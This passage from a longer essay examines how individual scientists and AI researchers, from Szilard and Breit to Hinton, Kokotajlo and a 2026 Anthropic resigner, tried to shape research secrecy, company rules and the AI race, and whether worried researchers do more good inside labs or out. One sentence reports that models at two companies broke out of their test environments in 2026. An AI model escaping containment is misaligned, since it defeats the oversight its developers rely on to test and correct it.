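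Persuading people one at a time still missed some of them. Nobody had asked two physicists at Berkeley to keep quiet, and in June 1940 they published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to bombs. By then another physicist, Gregory Breit, was organising a committee and writing to the editors of American journals. Editors sent the committee any paper they were unsure about, and it decided whether the journal should publish. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish withheld papers later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, although no law required anyone to obey it.

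The committee had better timing as well as better organisation. France was falling to the German army, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Szilard might also have succeeded if he had made his request in June 1940 instead of March 1939.

### When one refusal is enough

Szilard's plan needed every laboratory to agree. Suppose ten laboratories could each reveal a discovery, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to keep it secret. All ten will agree only 35 per cent of the time. If a campaigner instead needs only one of ten laboratories to start a neglected safety project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of saying yes, at least one will say yes 65 per cent of the time. Persuading individuals therefore works much better for starting research than for keeping it secret or stopping it.

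The calculation is too kind to Szilard, because the decisions weren't independent. Once Joliot refused, Columbia saw no point in holding back either.

AI companies already keep many results secret from their rivals for commercial reasons, so nobody has to persuade them to. But this secrecy may not delay rivals much. OpenAI announced that its reasoning model worked but didn't explain the method, and DeepSeek published a method of its own four months later. To match the effect of Fermi's silence about carbon, a company would have to hide even the fact that an approach had succeeded.

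Breit could also rely on a small number of editors. An AI researcher can post code or a blog post in minutes, and if arXiv rejects a paper, its author can put it somewhere else. A few companies control the scarce computing power that frontier AI requires, so an agreement to limit training might need fewer members than Szilard's plan did. But those members would sacrifice far more, because a company that stopped training could lose its customers, while physicists who withheld papers could carry on with their research. Fear of Germany also gave American physicists a reason to keep quiet, whereas American companies have a reason to hurry because they are competing with China.

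### The founding of Anthropic

Researchers who can't change their employer's direction can sometimes start a new organization. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first.

Supporters argue that a safety-minded company has to build frontier models to study them and to show competitors that precautions are affordable. Some evidence supports this. Within months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. Anthropic had trained an early version of its model Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders could also give processors to research they valued, such as interpretability, without asking OpenAI's leaders.

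Critics start with what the founders did before they left. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand processors at once, when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to move more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should get ahead but delay release, which would leave time to make the model safe. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and DeepMind soon put more resources into language models. The critics reject the claim that another company would have done the same, because Google's leaders made language models an urgent priority only after ChatGPT.

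Most of this happened at OpenAI, so it is better evidence about the founders' judgment than about their decision to leave. If they had stayed, they would probably have helped OpenAI build larger models and perhaps argued for more caution about releasing them. By leaving, they deprived OpenAI of that caution and gave it a strong competitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, counts Anthropic among the world's three most capable AI companies.

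The founders' departure changed the rules at several companies and the direction of research, because Anthropic could pay for the work its founders chose. It probably also made AI progress faster. The departure could reasonably be called a success by someone who mainly wants more safety research, or a disaster by someone who mainly wants slower progress. The founders had this much influence because they built an organisation and persuaded investors to pay for its processors, which few people who resign can do.

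### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and that Google had acted responsibly. He told the *New York Times* that he partly regretted his life's work, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done it if he hadn't.

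Hinton's departure drew a lot of publicity. Later that month he and hundreds of other researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Hinton's example may have made signing easier, but the organisers had other eminent supporters, and ChatGPT had already made the subject urgent.

There is little sign that Hinton's warning changed other researchers' minds. In the large October 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, compared with 69 per cent in a similar survey the year before. This comparison is crude. Safety research already had more support by 2023, so wanting it to have a still higher priority was a stronger demand.

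Google doesn't appear to have changed any rule or redirected any research because Hinton left. He hadn't asked it to, and had left so that he could speak to the public. He was 75 and would probably have stopped working there soon anyway.

### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it built more powerful AI. He refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

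After Vox reported on these agreements in May, Altman said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within about a week, OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

This is the clearest case of an individual changing a rule at an AI company, and the change covered hundreds of other people. Vox helped Kokotajlo by obtaining company documents that made the policy hard to deny, and the story appeared the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, when journalists were already paying attention to OpenAI. But the policy was also unusually vulnerable to one person because, like Szilard's plan, it depended on everyone keeping quiet. Kokotajlo wanted the policy to fail, unlike the person who refused to go along with Szilard.

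OpenAI gave up little by correcting the problem. Deleting the contract clause did not divert processors from any project, and keeping it would have made recruitment harder. There is no evidence that the company's research changed. Former employees did become freer to describe what they had seen, which could affect research indirectly if regulators or future recruits listen to them. Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about a race to build superhuman AI.

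### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a much broader complaint. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

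His accusation against Anthropic was less severe than those words suggest. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before he would have earned any shares. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also had less time than most colleagues to see how Anthropic made decisions.

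Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His view was much harder to dismiss than that of Coxon, who could be dismissed as a junior employee who had only just joined.

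*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other AI researchers outside the company backed the warning, while the Pentagon rejected it. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction*, that the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he had already been calling for regulation.

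Coxon is not known to have changed any rule at either company. Four days after his posts, Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and twelve weeks after them, Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models. But both companies had also discovered that summer that their models had broken out of test environments, which is a more likely reason for both decisions. Coxon also left the industry, so Anthropic lost one pretraining researcher it could probably replace.

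Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't explain what people were supposed to do. That is a fair criticism of Coxon's posts as a campaign, though a person can be right about a danger without knowing how to prevent it. This omission may also help explain why Kokotajlo got a concession and Coxon apparently didn't, despite reaching far more people. OpenAI could give Kokotajlo what he wanted by changing a contract, whereas Coxon objected to a race that neither company could end by itself.

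### Joining, staying out or speaking from within

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but made opposite decisions about whether to stay. People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether staying or leaving does more good.

The best argument for joining a frontier company is that its staff decide how to train the most capable models. A safety technique will probably not reach those models unless somebody inside tests it and argues for it. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has said that a large company is many separate groups, so an employee can learn which ones are open to persuasion. For example, the people who train the models may be happy to try a safer method even if the people who approve press interviews are overcautious.

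Critics reply that the company is likely to change the researcher first. Each compromise seems sensible when it comes up, and after a few years the only remaining reason to stay may be that someone worse would take the job. Respected safety researchers also make a company look responsible, which could weaken the case for regulating it. Anyone who takes a job for its influence could guard against gradual compromise by writing down in advance what would make them leave and giving a copy to a friend outside the company who will hold them to it.

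Replaceability supports only part of the case for joining. Suppose a company would fill a job on its capabilities team nine times out of ten even if a worried researcher turned it down. By accepting, the researcher adds on average only a tenth of a person's work to the race, so joining may do little harm. To do good, the researcher has to do something the replacement wouldn't, such as objecting to a dangerous experiment or refusing to hide a bad test result. A safety researcher has a stronger case for joining if the company would otherwise leave the position empty.

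People who stay out of AI companies don't speed up the race, and they can criticise the companies without asking permission. They can also do useful work on open-weight models. Their main problem is access to information. Even METR, which Anthropic invited to review its risks, depended on the company for the most important evidence. If everyone who worries stays out, the people inside will also find it easier to agree, and Asch's experiments suggest that the next employee with doubts would be less likely to mention them.

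A proposal that AI safety researchers debated in 2025 is meant to combine the advantages of both. Under it, some people worried about AI would still work at frontier companies, but they would say publicly that they would prefer countries to agree to stop building dangerous superintelligence. They would also press their employers to let staff say this without punishment. Others who worry about AI would praise those who speak out and be sceptical about the motives of those who join and stay silent.

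The proposal assumes that many people would stop if they expected others to stop too. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities said in the debate that a global moratorium would be better than the present race. The employee would probably quit if many people at rival companies felt the same way, but didn't believe they did. If enough people at those companies privately reason the same way, public statements could change what all of them do.

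Suppose two companies each gain 2 points if both slow down and nothing if both race. If only one slows down, it loses 2 points and its rival gains 1. A company that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will slow down expects 0 points from slowing down and 0.5 from racing, so it races. At 70 per cent, it expects 0.8 from slowing down and 0.7 from racing, so it slows down. Employees' statements might raise its confidence that much.

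Statements wouldn't have helped in the earlier example of the $1 billion safeguard, because each company did better without it even if its rival was certain to use it. Whether speaking out can slow the race therefore depends a good deal on how much a company would gain by being the only one to keep going. That gain could be enormous for a company close to building something extremely valuable, so statements would probably work best in support of a binding agreement.

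The Google DeepMind researcher thought that public statements would either go unnoticed or annoy senior managers, who might start to see all safety researchers as troublemakers. That would make it harder to get practical safety measures adopted. An internal memo could reach the same colleagues with less risk. Another safety researcher worried that calling for a pause too early would use up political support that people will need later, when there is better evidence of danger and AI systems can do more of the safety research. Rewarding people for speaking out could also push some to say more than they believe, and an employee who stays silent may think that a ban is a bad idea.

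Supporters replied that politicians who hear about the danger ask whether the experts want to stop, and may take silence to mean that they don't. An employee could answer that question with one sentence in an interview about something else. If a company stopped employees from giving interviews for saying so, outsiders would learn something important about how far to trust its safety researchers.

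Events since then have supported both sides. The Google DeepMind researcher had said it would be surprising if more than fifty employees across the companies called for everyone to stop. In 2026 more than a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier*, many more than a sceptic might have expected to speak publicly. But the petition asked for the means to slow down, not a halt, and Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Hubinger went much further in September and kept his job. A few weeks later, three safety researchers at OpenAI lost theirs. The company denies that this had anything to do with speaking out, but their colleagues may not be sure.

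A researcher who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly while at both, but later often could not identify anything specific worth fearing. Other employees may also overestimate the risk. Someone who is unsure could state their view in a large internal channel and see how managers react before deciding whether to say it publicly or leave.
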